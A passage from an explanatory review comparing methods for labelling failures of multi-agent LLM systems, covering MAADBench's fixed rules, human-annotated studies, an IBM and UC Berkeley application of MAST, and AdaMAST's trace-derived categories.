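Fixed rules have the advantage of giving the same label every time. *MAADBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting anomalies in multi-agent systems, uses a program to turn the error code of each failed action into a MAST category, then compares five models by the results. It adds two groups of its own, one for the failures of a single agent, such as bad arithmetic, and one for errors passed on from earlier steps. Its rules count any failure downstream of another as passed on, so a model that fails early will have a high share of passed-on errors, even if some of its later mistakes had nothing to do with the first.

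In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, language models and keyword searches only suggested candidate labels, and people decided the final labels used in the published statistics. A second annotator, trained on separate material and unable to see the earlier labels or the model's output, also labelled 150 failures from GitHub, 50 steps without a failure and 80 records from the literature. The steps without a failure make it possible to measure how often annotators report a failure that isn't there. This approach takes far more human time per label than using a judge, so the statistics cover fewer cases than MAST-Data does.

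Even with better labels, one list of categories may not suit every system. IBM Research and UC Berkeley's *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* applies MAST to 310 traces of agents that handle incidents in IT systems, and claims to show exactly what broke and how to fix it. But a MAST category only names a kind of failure, and a category found in 30% of 310 traces has a sampling margin of about five percentage points before any judge error. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026), whose code is hosted alongside MAST's, argues that a system's categories have to come from its own traces. In its method, AdaMAST, a language model writes the categories, and these matched the experts' labels on TRAIL better than TRAIL's own list did. If that holds more widely, a team using its own categories could describe its failures better but couldn't compare its percentages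 with other teams'.
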